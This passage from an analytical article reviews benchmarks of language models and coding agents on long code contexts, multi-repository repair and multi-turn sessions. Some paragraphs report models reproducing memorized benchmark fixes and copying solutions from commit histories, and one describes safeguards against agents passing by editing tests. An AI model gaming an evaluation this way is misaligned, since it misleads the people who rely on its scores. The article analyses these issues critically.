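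Some of the 31 points come from formatting errors rather than from misunderstanding the code. An answer had to match the expected text exactly, so `abc` without quotation marks counted as wrong. Such errors made up 35% of the failures of Qwen-2.5-14B, a general-purpose model, but only 5% for its code-trained counterpart. Wrong values were still the largest group of errors for every model. Some models ignored the order in which the program runs, for example by answering with a variable that the test defines only later.

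A second task was to list all the files that a test runs. Models mostly named correct files but left many out. With no irrelevant files in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's precision was 95% and its recall 36%. *RepoReasoner* concludes that models identify direct imports but miss files several links away. That is plausible, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the prompt always contained every file in the chain. If some were missing, recall would be low for any model.

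The similarly named RepoReason, by Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, uses the same kind of hidden value but measures what makes a test hard. Its 2,492 tasks come from seven Python projects. The models weren't given the code in the prompt. They worked as agents that could open and read files but not edit them or run anything. For each task, the researchers traced the program and kept only the steps that affected the hidden value. From these they calculated three numbers:

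- **Reading load:** the lines of code in the functions that affect the answer.
- **Simulation depth:** the number of steps that change the program's data on the way to the answer.
- **Integration width:** the number of separate inputs that together determine the answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 67.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 56.9% of the time. On the hardest group of tasks, they scored 47.4% and 30.9%. Accuracy fell sharply once the relevant code exceeded about 600 lines, which is only 6,000 to 12,000 tokens, and it also fell beyond about 100 steps. When an answer depended on more than 20 inputs, most models scored below 40%.

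Li and colleagues call integration width the main bottleneck because it still predicted failure after they controlled for the other two measures. But the effect is small. Width's strongest correlation with accuracy was −0.234, for GPT-5.2, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether that model was right. Most of a task's difficulty must come from other factors, perhaps the type of reasoning it requires. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 80% on a library for networks but only 51% on one for symbolic mathematics.

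In one of their examples, a task from the network library, a model had to list the paths of at most two links between two points. It built the network and found the paths correctly, but then ignored the limit and included paths with three or four links. A model could miss the billing fault in a similar way, by tracing the call, the price and the exchange rate correctly and then applying the wrong rounding rule.

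These two benchmarks also show how memorization can raise scores. *RepoReason* changed the inputs in the projects' own tests and ran the code again to get new answers. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus scored 73.2% on the original tests and 61.0% on the changed ones. In *RepoReasoner*, DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 69.1% to 65.0% after a similar change. Memorization may not explain all of that drop, because the rewriting tool had instructions to make the new tests more complex.

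### Fixing a bug in a single answer

The other half of *LongCodeBench* has 600 real bugs, 100 at each length. The prompt contains a description of the bug, the files the original programmer changed, and enough other files from the repository to reach the chosen length. The model gets one attempt to write a patch (a list of changes in a fixed format), which must pass the project's tests. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed.

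| Model | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 29% to 3% is the benchmark's best-known result. The bugs and repositories again differ at each length, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady up to 256,000 tokens on the same bugs. Oddly, GPT-4.1 answered 80% of the questions about million-token repositories but fixed almost nothing, even at 32,000 tokens. Rando and colleagues suggest that newer models have become more specialised. Trouble with the patch format seems at least as likely an explanation, since GPT-4.1 could evidently understand similar code.

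In a 2026 paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Raju and colleagues compared models that answer once with models that work as agents. They first ran mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model types commands and sees the results, on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues whose descriptions and tests people have checked. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, resolved 31%, DeepSeek-R1-0528 resolved 30.3%, and Qwen3-32B resolved 15.2%.

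These runs were short. Successful ones mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, including everything the agent had read and written. Failed runs tended to be longer for all three models, but the researchers say they can't tell whether the growing context made the models perform worse or harder bugs took more work.

They then removed the agent. For 100 issues from the same benchmark, they built 64,000-token prompts from search results, making sure to include every file the correct patch changes. The model had to write the patch in one answer. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7% and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Only GPT-5-nano was tested in both experiments, so the direct comparison is its fall from 31% to zero.

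Many of the patches were malformed. Some changed files that don't exist, and others had wrong line numbers in their headers. A header such as `@@ -40,6 +40,7 @@` means that six lines starting at line 40 become seven. If these numbers don't match the lines that follow, the patch may not apply, even if the fix is right. Raju and colleagues confirmed by hand that their software hadn't caused the errors, but they don't report how many patches failed because they were malformed and how many contained a wrong fix.

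The paper concludes that long prompts exceed what current models can reason about effectively. The experiment can't establish that, because it never tests the single-answer task with a short prompt. A model that answers once can't search for a line or try again after an error message, as an agent can, and it has to count lines correctly in a file it can't reopen. GPT-5-nano might have fixed few bugs this way even with 5,000 tokens of code. The two models tested are also a weak basis for a claim about current models, because one is a very small commercial model and the other activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

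*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) provides more direct evidence that extra code can harm a repair. It compares repairs of the same bugs with different amounts of context. One bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, made comparisons between zero and a Boolean constant inconsistent. The model wrote a small, correct patch when given the faulty file, but attempted a speculative redesign when given more context. For other bugs, the model needed the added code to understand the fault. The best amount of context therefore depends on the bug, which makes it hard to choose before knowing the cause.

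### Finding, following and writing

Finding the code seems to be the smallest of the three problems in these tests. Most models could locate a planted function anywhere in the prompt, and poor search hurt DeepSeek-R1's performance only a third as much as the mistakes it made when it had the right files. But that ratio comes from short prompts and fairly small projects, and poor search would presumably do more harm in a repository with dozens of functions named `convert`.

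The very low bug-fixing scores are probably due in large part to the difficulty of writing the patch. This failure is the least likely to last, because software can replace the patch format. For example, an agent that edits a file directly doesn't have to calculate a patch header.

Some of the problems with following links seem to be easing. Decoys and awkward ordering hurt GPT-4o much less than the small models of its time, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores at picking one of eight similar passages suggest that the leading models have improved further. A model that writes out its reasoning can also follow a three-step chain one call at a time. But the collapse beyond a sliding window comes from the design, so it should persist in any model that relies on sliding windows alone. Designs such as DeepSeek-V4 add other routes to distant text.

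Keeping track of many inputs and changes at once is the weakness most likely to remain. It appeared in the newest models tested here, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only a few hundred lines of relevant code, and the work grows with the number of inputs and changes to combine. Better models have since come out, so the thresholds of 600 lines and 20 inputs are probably too low now. Neither model could run the program, and doing so would have revealed the hidden value immediately.

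To measure how much prompt length alone reduces performance, researchers would need to test a current model on the same bugs at every length, starting with only the necessary files, and let it edit those files directly.

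## Coding agents on one repository and on several

A coding agent avoids some of the problems of long prompts by choosing what to read. At each step the model replies with a command, and the harness runs it. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

### The billing fault, step by step

Suppose a programmer tells an agent that a $2.50 item used to cost €2.13 and now costs €2.12, and gives it access to both repositories. A successful run might go like this:

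1. The agent searches the billing code for `"EUR"` and gets about 30 matching lines, including `total = convert(price, "EUR")`.
2. It opens the 60 lines around that call, along with the import that shows where `convert` comes from.
3. It searches the converter's repository for `def convert` and opens the definition, which has `rounding="half_even"` as its default.
4. It looks up the history of that line and finds that the default was `"half_up"` until last month.
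5. It writes a test that expects €2.13 and runs it. The test fails with €2.12, which confirms the cause.
6. It changes the call to `convert(price, "EUR", rounding="half_up")`, then runs the new test and the rest of the billing tests.

Including the test output, the agent has read perhaps 250 lines, or 2,500 to 5,000 tokens. This is less than half a percent of the median large Python repository. The agent uses each search result to decide where to look next, and it never needs the rest of the code.

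The fourth step is the least certain. Nothing in the definition suggests that the default is new, so the agent has to think to check the history. If it has only an installed copy of the converter, there may be no history, and the agent would then have to download an older version and compare the two.

Agents can process a lot of text even with small windows. In a simple harness, the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. If the context grows steadily to T tokens over n steps, the model processes about nT/2 tokens in total. For example, a run of 60 steps that ends at 30,000 tokens adds up to about 900,000. Raju and colleagues found that successful runs stayed short, yet Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists 500,000 to 1.1 million tokens per task for leading models. This repeated processing probably explains the difference.

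### How SWE-bench scores a repair

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that decide its score. Some of these tests fail on the old code, and the rest already pass. A task counts as resolved only if all of them pass after the agent's change.

This method is objective, but it depends on the tests accepting any correct solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original programmer added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it. The name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that doesn't use it fails. In another task, the tests cover three faults in a SymPy function, but only one appears in the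 description.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude tasks with flawed tests or descriptions. Experts reviewed 1,699 problems for OpenAI in 2024 and kept 500. OpenAI later audited 138 of these that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws of this kind in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks.

OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the answers. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a bug in Django, a web framework. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task and its fix from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026.

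Scores have kept rising. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard, which now lists the test as archived. If Vals AI used the original 500 tasks and tests, Opus 5 failed only 15 of them, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. A lucky guess at a name may be enough to solve some of these, but memorization is a likely explanation for many. A low score on Verified can still show that a model is bad at repairs, but the test can no longer rank the best models.

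### SWE-bench Pro and its successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, and the best models initially scored about 23%. Eight months later, the top score was 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this test too and withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Broken tasks can also be too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

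Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had dropped the test for that reason.

The harness and settings also differ between published scores. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but most of its scores were reported by the companies themselves. Scale AI's own ranking uses the same harness for every model, and Muse Spark 1.1 leads it with 61.5%. The lists have different models at the top, so the harness can't explain the whole gap. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* quotes 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 from an Anthropic document that doesn't specify the harness or the subset of tasks.

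Newer benchmarks require more than passing the project's tests. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote grading criteria for tasks from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails an essential criterion; otherwise, it receives a weighted score. Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "tasteful" solve rate on its Senior SWE-Bench.

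| Test | Best score | Model | Date of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | 97.0% | Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, mostly company-reported (Morph) | 89.9% | Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, same harness for all (Morph) | 61.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 | November 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (Cognition) | 45.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 |
| Senior SWE-Bench (Snorkel AI) | 34.7% | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 |

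Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has an interest in showing that the work is unfinished, but one of its criteria bears directly on distant context. If a task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent should fix both, which requires searching for the second bug without being told about it.

### How much of the needed code agents find

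A resolve rate doesn't show whether an agent failed to find the right code or failed to use it. *ContextBench* (2026) distinguishes these two failures using 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight languages. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two similar sets, and the selection favors hard tasks and those with changes in widely separated places.

Developers started from each correct fix and marked the code a programmer would need in order to write that fix. GPT-5 then tried to solve the task using only the marked code. If it failed five times, two more developers marked the code independently. In another check, on 82 tasks, the code needed for two different correct fixes to the same issue overlapped by about 95%.

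The average task needed about 460 lines from four files, or 4,600 to 9,200 tokens. Python tasks averaged 225 lines and C tasks 916. The next table shows how four models did on a subset of 500 tasks with mini-SWE-agent, the simple harness that Raju and colleagues used. The figure for lines read is average steps multiplied by average lines per step, so it is approximate and may count some lines twice.

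| Model | Needed files found | Needed lines found | Share of retrieved lines that were needed | Lines read per task | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 700 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 430 | 53% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 270 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 200 | 36% |

These models missed between 39% and 69% of the lines they needed because they stopped reading too early or read in the wrong places. They can't have run out of context, because even 700 lines is at most 14,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro read only about 200 lines per task and could hardly have found all the needed code.

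Models that found more of the needed lines also resolved more tasks, but this is weak evidence that better search causes better repairs. The comparison covers only four models, and a model that is better at searching is probably better at programming too. A model can also succeed without finding every line marked as needed, since its training data may have covered how a popular library works.

Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it had relied on. All four models left out some of the needed code they had opened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop from needed code opened to needed code listed was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. A list that a model writes afterwards is an imperfect record of what it used, but the result resembles the controlled experiments in which models could recite a fact but not solve a problem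 with it.

More elaborate harnesses didn't help much. With GPT-5 as the model, mini-SWE-agent found 61% of the needed lines using ordinary shell commands, while four harnesses with special search or navigation tools found 46 to 58%. Their resolve rates were 45 to 51%, compared with 47% for mini-SWE-agent. All these models are more than a generation old, so newer ones may search more thoroughly.

### Tasks that reach beyond one repository

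SWE-bench assumes that the issue and the repository together contain everything the agent needs. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, collected 500 tasks from 246 repositories that depart from this in four ways:

- **Cross-repository issues.** The original programmer's proposed fix linked to information outside the repository, such as a related project. Each task has 1.3 such links on average.
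- **Specialist issues.** The fix requires knowledge of a scientific or engineering field, such as quantum physics or seismology. Three experts had to approve each task.
- **Dependency migrations.** A library has changed in a way that breaks the project. The agent's environment has the new version of the library and the project's old code.
- **Building from a document.** The agent starts with an empty folder and a description of what the software should do.

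To prevent cheating, Chen and colleagues deleted all project history after the starting point, so an agent couldn't look up the fix there. They also copied each agent's changes into a clean environment and restored the original test files before running them, so an agent couldn't pass by editing the tests. For agents with web access, their software blocked the project's own pages in search results and shell commands. Before accepting a task, they ran the relevant tests five times to exclude tests that pass or fail at random.

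DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness, with and without web tools. GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, OpenAI's harness, first with its usual instructions and then with instructions to make web search part of the work. Scores are resolve rates, except on the task of building from a document, where they are the average share of tests passed.

| Task type | Tasks | Average change | DeepSeek, no web tools | DeepSeek, web tools | GPT-5.4, usual instructions | GPT-5.4, told to search |
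|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-repository | 200 | 4 files, 191 lines | 44.0% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 55.2% |
| Specialist | 72 | 4 files, 158 lines | 38.9% | 43.1% | 41.7% | 61.1% |
| Migration | 178 | 8 files, 282 lines | 44.4% | 47.2% | 44.4% | 48.6% |
| From a document | 50 | 27 files, 3,528 lines | 57.2% | 56.2% | 61.6% | 61.7% |

Chen and colleagues report an average change of 10.9 files and about 1,040 lines, but this gives the four types equal weight. Weighted by the number of tasks, the average is about 8 files and 550 lines.

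GPT-5.4 did about as well on cross-repository issues as on migrations, so going beyond one repository doesn't seem especially difficult. DeepSeek resolved 44% of the cross-repository issues without any web tools. Many of them can evidently be solved without looking up the other project online, perhaps because the model's training covered it or because an installed copy is available. These tasks require a change in only one repository, so in that respect they are easier than the login bug in *CrossSWE*, which needed coordinated changes in two.

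The instructions to search raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on cross-repository issues and 19 on specialist ones. GPT-5.4 made about 2.8 times as many web searches as it had with the usual instructions. The four-point gain on migrations is only about seven tasks and could easily be chance. The larger gains also need some caution, because Chen and colleagues describe blocking project pages as part of their own web tools. If the blocking didn't cover the search built into Codex, GPT-5.4 could have found some of the original fixes.

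Web tools had mixed effects on the eight models in the main OpenHands comparison. Of 32 pairs of scores, 20 rose, 10 fell and 2 stayed the same. Three failures show how a search can go wrong:

- An agent working on a weather-data library needed the source code of a remote server. It found only a help page, which said that a query could use "just a timestamp", and guessed the rest wrongly.
- An agent assumed that a project used a recent version of Django. It followed a pattern from that version and broke the older one that was installed.
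- An agent searched for how a code-checking tool groups its checks into "families". Most of the results were about unrelated subjects, including building design and legal software. It fell back on a general method that registered a plugin twice.

The Django mistake is the most relevant to the billing fault. A web search for `convert` would probably return the latest version's documentation, which lists `half_even` as the default and doesn't mention the old rule. The agent has to check which version each repository uses before relying on that documentation.

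GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are the newest models in these results. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE*, a small test from September 2026, covers later models on private company code, often spread over several services. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.2%. One task was to repair a billing service that had stopped charging tax. Some businesses set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service and some charge none, while certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent had to apply all these rules and report each paid invoice to the tax service.

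Using private code mostly prevents agents from relying on memorized answers. But there are only ten tasks, each attempted eight times, so a single task can move a score by ten points. The results show that recent agents still fail at realistic work across services, but they are not enough to rank the agents.

### Does codebase size matter?

*CodeScaleBench* (Jarmak, 2026) tested whether better search tools help more in larger codebases. Jarmak works for Sourcegraph, which sells the tools tested. The 370 tasks come from more than 40 repositories, including Linux and Kubernetes (a system for running software on many computers). Some involve changing code, and others finding and explaining code across an organisation's repositories.

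Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted each task with two setups, both using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In one, it had all the code on its machine and ordinary tools such as text search. In the other, it had no local source code and used 13 Sourcegraph tools, which can search by keyword or meaning and find every use of a function. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Lines of code | Tasks | Ordinary tools | Sourcegraph tools | Difference |
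|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 400,000 | 3 | 0.850 | 0.770 | −0.080 |
| 400,000 to 2 million | 8 | 0.140 | 0.399 | +0.259 |
| 2 to 8 million | 48 | 0.521 | 0.483 | −0.037 |
| 8 to 40 million | 166 | 0.489 | 0.544 | +0.055 |
| Over 40 million | 145 | 0.462 | 0.492 | +0.030 |

The average gain was 0.035, and Jarmak treats differences below 0.05 as doubtful. The gain doesn't grow steadily with codebase size. It is largest in a size group with only eight tasks, disappears in the next group and is small after that. With ordinary tools, the agent did nearly as well on codebases above 40 million lines as on those between 2 and 8 million. The tasks differ between groups, but these results give little evidence that size alone makes an agent fail if it can search.

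Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* draws on the same results but shows only the two smallest groups, which contain 11 of the 370 tasks. It concludes that agents with ordinary tools begin to struggle systematically above about 400,000 lines, but 11 tasks are far too few to support that threshold. The article also describes Sourcegraph's tools as 30% cheaper to use, whereas Jarmak found that they raised the average cost per task by about 13%. Both report that the tools made the agent faster.

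Individual runs show more about how searches fail. In one, the agent had to trace how Kubernetes allocates resources across 1.4 million lines of code in 22,000 files. With ordinary tools, it followed one import after another for 6,000 seconds and produced nothing. With an index, it made 14 searches and one request to list every use of a function, and scored 0.90 after 89 seconds. But a single improvement this large would raise the average of an eight-task group by 0.11, which is a good reason not to generalise from that group.

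Finding more code didn't reliably lead to better answers. The agent found 56% of the relevant files with the Sourcegraph tools and 33% without them. But across tasks, improvements in search ranking correlated only weakly with improvements in score (0.13), and that correlation could be chance. According to Sourcegraph, the tools improved file-selection accuracy more on tasks with several repositories than on tasks with one. Yet the score fell slightly, by 0.024, on the tasks that Jarmak labels cross-repository discovery.

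### When many files have to agree

Agents also have difficulty changing many files that depend on each other. In one of Jarmak's tasks, the agent had to restructure part of Strata, a finance library. With ordinary tools, it changed two of the seven files that needed changing. Sourcegraph notes that each change was correct within its own file, but the code became inconsistent because some files followed the new rules and others the old ones. The agent scored 0.32, compared with 0.80 when it found all seven files.

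*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. In each of its 115 tasks, an agent has to turn one release of an open-source project into the next. The agent gets the old code and a list of features to add, usually about five, with details such as function names and default values. The median reference solution changes 3,700 lines across 51 files. Agents had two hours per task, and each feature had its own tests.

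| Model, in OpenHands | All features pass | Average share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.9% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 48.6% |

In the tasks it failed, Claude Opus 4.7 still completed about half of the work on average, with harder features given more weight. Xu and colleagues say that agents often finish several features and then stall where the parts have to work together.

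Some of the gap between the two columns comes from the scoring. If a model had an independent 69% chance of completing each of five features, it would complete all five only 16% of the time (0.692⁵). Claude Opus 4.7 did so 39% of the time, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. Some projects may be hard throughout, or one early mistake may spoil several features. Either way, a low rate of complete success doesn't by itself show a failure of coordination.

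Results are similar when agents build software from a document. GPT-5.4 passed about 62% of the tests in *BeyondSWE*, but only 2 of the 50 repositories passed every test. Partial success is useful to a programmer who can finish the work, but software with one missing connection may not run at all.

### Has search replaced long context?

These results may mean that agents have made long context unnecessary. The average *ContextBench* task needs fewer than 10,000 tokens of code, and the top models solve nearly all SWE-bench Verified tasks with a simple harness. Codebase size made little difference in Jarmak's results, even though the largest repositories did not fit in any context window.

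However, the choice of tasks favors this reading. Fixes in SWE-bench Verified average about 12 lines in one or two files, according to Chen and colleagues, and the issue usually describes a visible symptom, so these tasks need little context. *ContextBench* also uses the finished fix to identify the needed code. An agent doesn't have that fix, so it may have to read and reject many other lines before it finds those 460.

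The evidence better fits the other reading, that agents have moved the difficulty to search and coordination. The models in *ContextBench* missed much of the needed code even though their context windows had plenty of room left, and agents did worst when they had to complete many related changes. But the difficulty has also shrunk, because an agent can now do routine repairs in a repository far larger than its window, which none of the earlier neural models could.

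A long window may still matter for the broadest changes. The 3,700 changed lines of a typical *RoadmapBench* task take up 37,000 to 74,000 tokens, not counting the surrounding code or test output. An agent with a small window couldn't keep all of its own changes in context as it worked. None of these studies tested the same agent with windows of different sizes, so they can't show how much a longer window helps.

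The size of the context window hardly matters for the billing fault, because the repair is one line and the evidence fits on a few screens. If the company then decides that every call to `convert` must specify a rounding rule, an agent can use an exact search to find the calls in the repositories it has access to, and tests can catch any it misses. It can't find calls in a repository that nobody has told it about, however large its window is.

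## Long sessions and reasoning in many steps

An error in a single answer does limited harm because the programmer can reject the answer and ask again, but in a long session, later work builds on the error. Suppose an agent reads the converter's code early on and wrongly concludes that the converter still rounds half-cents up. The agent may then rely on that conclusion to write tests, change invoices and explain the missing cent to the programmer. By the time something fails, the definition the agent misread may be 100,000 tokens back, or a summary may have replaced it.

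### When every step has to succeed

The simplest model of a long task gives every step the same probability of success, p. It assumes that the steps are independent and that one error ruins the task. The probability of completing t steps is then:

P = pᵗ

At 99% reliability, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they do so about 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

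H = ln s / ln p

| Reliability per step | 100 steps all succeed | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

One error need not ruin the task if the agent checks its work. If tests catch a share c of the errors and the agent repairs all of those, the chance that a step leaves an error behind is (1 − p)(1 − c). With 99% reliability per step and tests that catch nine errors in ten, that chance is 0.1%. The 100-step task then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%, with no improvement in the model. The benefit depends on what the tests cover, and a casual test would miss the new rounding rule.

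### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula also assumes that reliability stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

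To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone did little to reduce their accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. One possible explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

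Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, while large models that answered immediately could add no more than six. If the simple formula applied, GPT-5's result would imply a reliability of about 99.99% per step. Adding numbers is much easier than programming, but the experiment is good evidence that snowballing errors come from training and are not a fixed property of language models.

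### The same task in pieces

Users rarely state everything they want in one message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this matters by giving models the same task both as one complete instruction and through a simulated user, who began with the general aim and revealed at most one further detail per turn. In the conversational version, one mathematics problem started with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and the user only later supplied the number of snowballs he needed and the rate at which they melted.

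They tested 15 models on 600 instructions and ran each version ten times. The table shows the average scores out of 100 for two of the strongest models.

| Task | GPT-4.1, at once | GPT-4.1, in pieces | Gemini 2.5 Pro, at once | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software services | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
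| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

Scores fell by an average of 39% across all the models and tasks. This is a relative loss, so a fall from 90 to 55 would count as 39%. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

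Lost distant context can't be the main cause either, because these tasks were short, apart from the summaries. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse even when the instruction came in two pieces. The models tended to guess the missing details, give a complete answer too early and then stick to it when new information arrived. For example, a programmer might ask for euro invoices in one message and mention the shared converter in the next. A model that has already written its own conversion code may add a call to the shared converter to that code, which then rounds the price twice.

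The models could often still do the task, but not consistently. Laban and colleagues compared the best and worst runs of each instruction (the 90th and 10th percentiles). The best runs scored 16% lower than with the full instruction, and the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. Removing the randomness from the models' word choice helped little.

The simulated conversations were harder for the models than real ones in one way, because the simulated user only supplied the next detail after a wrong guess, whereas a real programmer might object. They were easier in two other ways. The simulated user never changed its mind, and the models could make several attempts, since the conversation ended as soon as any answer was right.

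Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On the Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These are absolute losses, so they can't be compared with the 33%. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It describes Astra as better in this respect but published no score for it.

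### Deleting or repeating earlier messages

If early guesses cause the loss in performance, deleting them should help. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, leaving out the model's past replies recovered part of the loss.

Li and colleagues tested this on all six kinds of task by replacing every earlier model reply in finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and having the model write its last answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22.3 points for calls to software services but fell by 13.3 for Python functions, perhaps because the deleted replies contained a working draft. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, about half of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since a second run can differ from the first.

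They also removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations in which the model had done much worse than with the full instruction. In 151 of them, removing a single reply improved the score. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the effect, so a harness that deletes the oldest messages would often delete the wrong ones.

Repeating the user's requests is another option. When Laban and colleagues added a last message that restated every detail, GPT-4o recovered about half of its loss and GPT-4o mini recovered 44%. Real users don't know which message will be their last, so the researchers also tried repeating all the earlier details in every message. With that method, GPT-4o recovered 18% and GPT-4o mini 31%. For a conversation that has gone wrong, The Decoder reports that they recommend asking the model to summarise the requests and starting again from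 the summary, which keeps what the user wanted and drops the model's guesses.

### Sessions of up to 50 turns

These conversations lasted only a few turns and did not involve a codebase. In *LoCoBench-Agent*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned the 8,000 artificial tasks of *LoCoBench* into sessions of up to 50 turns. An agent normally started with only the project's introductory file, a list of file names and the names of the files where the program starts. It had to use search and reading tools to find the code.

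Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had nearly the same "comprehension" score at every project size, between 0.71 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that agents cope well with long contexts, but the score doesn't measure that very well. It averages five things: the variety and success of the agent's tool calls, its consistency with earlier turns, consistent naming and style across files, imports that lead to real files, and readable code. An agent could do well on most of these and still write a change that doesn't work.

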